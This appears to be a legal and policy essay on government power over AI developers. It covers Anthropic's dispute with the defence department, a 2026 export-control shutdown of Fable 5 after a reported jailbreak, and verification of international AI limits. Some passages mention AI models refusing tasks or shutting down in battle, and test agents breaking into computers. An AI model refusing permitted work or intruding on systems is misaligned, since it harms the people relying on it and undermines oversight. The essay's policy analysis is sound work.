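- Governments have to defend the country. A developer can help a water utility find flaws in its software, but it cannot decide how to respond to an attack by a foreign state. Nor will it pay to protect every small town. Liu reports testimony that an AI-assisted attack on a utility in Monterrey, Mexico, failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, and that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.
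- Police and courts have to deal with criminals. A developer can close an account and report what it saw, but it has no business searching homes or arresting people. If it watches all its customers on the government's behalf, it may also weaken the rules that limit what the police can search without a warrant.
- Voters and their representatives have to make political choices, such as how much surveillance to allow and whether to go to war. A developer can give evidence and argue for its own view.

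### Persuasion and coercion

American officials may ask a company for almost anything, criticise it by name and urge its customers to leave. But the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids them to use threats to suppress views they dislike.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked one distributor in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the listed books, and he stopped selling them. The state argued that the commission only gave advice, since it had no power to ban anything. The Court looked at the practical effect and held that the commission's practice was unconstitutional censorship.

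In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had a valid claim if this was true. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but could not use her power over insurers to punish the NRA's advocacy.

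Suppose an official threatens to ask Congress for a law unless a developer monitors its test agents better. He is entitled to do that, and he is not trying to silence anyone. If he instead threatens to hold up the developer's export licences unless it stops publishing research on the dangers of AI, he has probably broken the rule in *Vullo*. Most government requests about AI safety are more like the first example, so the First Amendment gives developers limited protection against them. For those requests, it is more useful to ask whether any statute gives the official the power he is threatening to use.

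The First Amendment also limits what a government can make a company say. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let states require businesses to give customers factual and uncontroversial information about their services, if the requirement is not too burdensome. But in 2018 it ruled against a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy clinics tell clients about state-funded abortions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech. The court said this forced the companies to express opinions on contested subjects.

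A law that requires a developer to report when its agents break into someone's computers is therefore fairly safe from legal challenge, because the report would mostly contain facts. A law that required the developer to declare its model an unacceptable danger would be much easier to challenge. Safety frameworks mix facts with opinions, but SB 53 lets each company choose its own opinions, which should help California defend the law. In October the White House also asked mainly for facts when it demanded disclosure, so the more serious legal weakness of that demand is that no statute backs it.

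### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

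On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

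Amodei publicly refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes.

Elected governments should decide how to fight wars, so Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic tried to "seize veto power" over military operations would be serious if it were true. But a supplier can decline work without deciding anything for the army, just as a trainer who refuses to prepare dogs to attack people leaves the police free to hire someone else. Amodei accepted that military decisions belonged to the department and offered to help it switch suppliers, and Hegseth told him there were many others. A department official made a more troubling allegation, that Anthropic had expected the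 department to call in real time whenever it wanted an exception to the two restrictions. That arrangement would have given the company something close to a veto in an emergency.

Two courts have ruled on the designations and disagreed.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Statute behind the designation | A defence purchasing law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
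| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did the statute allow the designation? | No | Yes |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin applied a retaliation test that required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway, but Lin found that it had not. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the department wrote in its own memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press.

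Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had argued in March that refusing a contract term might not be speech, but that a retaliation claim could still succeed. Lin treated Anthropic's statements about its restrictions as protected speech. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could order unrelated companies to avoid Anthropic as punishment for its criticism. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

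In Washington, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Defense Department could simply not buy Claude if it didn't suit the department's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority still thought the supply-risk designation was reasonable. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

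Nobody in Lin's court disputed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or switch off a model after delivering it, which largely resolves the concern about sabotage. It does less to resolve the concern that Claude might refuse a task in battle because of how Anthropic trained it. The department can test for such refusals beforehand, though it may not find them all. Even so, a model's tendency to refuse is a good reason to buy a different model, but a much weaker reason to label its maker a security risk.

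On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Until a higher court settles the disagreement, a developer that refuses a military contract over safety could lose more than the contract. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars.

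### The export-control action

In June 2026 the government turned to export law in a dispute with Anthropic over Fable 5. A researcher at Amazon, one of Anthropic's major investors, had found a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. According to David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

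On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter came ten days after Trump's order on voluntary vetting (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). That order disclaimed any authority to require licences for AI models, but the Commerce Department was now requiring one under export law.

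It is doubtful that export law gave Commerce this power. The rules cover both sending technology abroad and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has released the model to them. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might send the model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert could laboriously work out its source code. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it barred foreigners of every nationality.

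Rozenshtein finds Commerce's case more plausible, because export law covers some technical information and a model's answers might contain it, perhaps as instructions for attacking a computer network. That reasoning would more easily justify controlling certain answers than banning all foreign access. He also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

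The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could find too. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Commerce let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and the remaining controls ended on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Another company sued over the letter on 23 June, but no court appears to have decided whether Commerce acted lawfully.

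*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* fit this case less well than they fit the defence dispute, because the letter was about access to a model and not about Anthropic's opinions. There were some grounds for suspicion, since the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities and Hegseth celebrated the action in public. But the clearest fault was procedural. Commerce published no standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous, and it gave Anthropic no details to respond to before the order took effect. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair process. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to create such a process.

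The outcome also makes it harder to describe the government's other requests as voluntary. Anthropic had been unable to sell its best product for more than two weeks when it promised the early access that Trump's order had left optional.

### Verification and foreign competition

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. In this case the controls took effect within hours because Anthropic kept the models on servers it controlled and obeyed the order. They would have achieved little if the weights had already been on thousands of computers around the world.

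Koonin (2026, *Regulating AI Development*), a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, thinks a country can regulate how people use AI within its borders, but doubts that any government can restrain the development of more powerful models worldwide. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose makers need uranium or plutonium and large plants that inspectors can find. A data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one forecasting the weather, and the finished model is a file that someone can send across the world in seconds.

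He also expects countries to break any agreement that becomes burdensome to keep. They have often missed their targets for greenhouse gases, and powerful AI offers military advantages as well as economic ones. A secretive government could cheat, while everyone could see whether an open society was complying. Countries would face the same problem as companies A and B, but with no regulator to fine them. The benefits of AI make restraint even harder, because doctors, farmers and programmers would object to losing better tools.

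Koonin is too pessimistic about verification when he writes that a bedroom could serve as a laboratory. That is true of small models, but training one above California's threshold would take ten thousand chips about 290 days. Just Security points out that a handful of firms make the advanced chips and a few cloud providers supply most of the access to them, so governments have something to monitor. Governments could probably find a large data centre, but Koonin is right that they could not easily tell what it was being used for without its owner's cooperation.

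Koonin also warns that a developer who disliked American supervision could move abroad or publish its model. But it would still need chips, and it would have to obey the European AI Act to serve European customers.

Despite his doubts, Koonin wants frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, test results and incidents. A government body would see these records in confidence and could require precautions. Internationally, he favours narrow agreements, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. He opposes requiring approval before release, but he would still give the federal government more power over developers than Congress had given it by early December 2026.

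Senators argued about foreign competition at the hearing on 30 September. Gary Peters, a Democrat, feared that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down and China did not. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but said that if America paused, "we're not going to see China pause". Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let rogue AI agents operate freely in its economy.

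Ernst and Gallego could both be right. China's government has strong reasons to keep agents under control at home, but it could do that and still develop more powerful models as fast as possible. Gallego's point is therefore a reason to expect some Chinese safeguards but not a pause in development.

The argument about China is stronger against some precautions than others. A year-long halt by every American company might let a Chinese company take the lead. Keeping test agents off the live internet, as OpenAI now does during frontier training, causes much less delay. Better protection for model weights can even help the United States stay ahead, because a competitor that steals a finished model does not have to develop its own.
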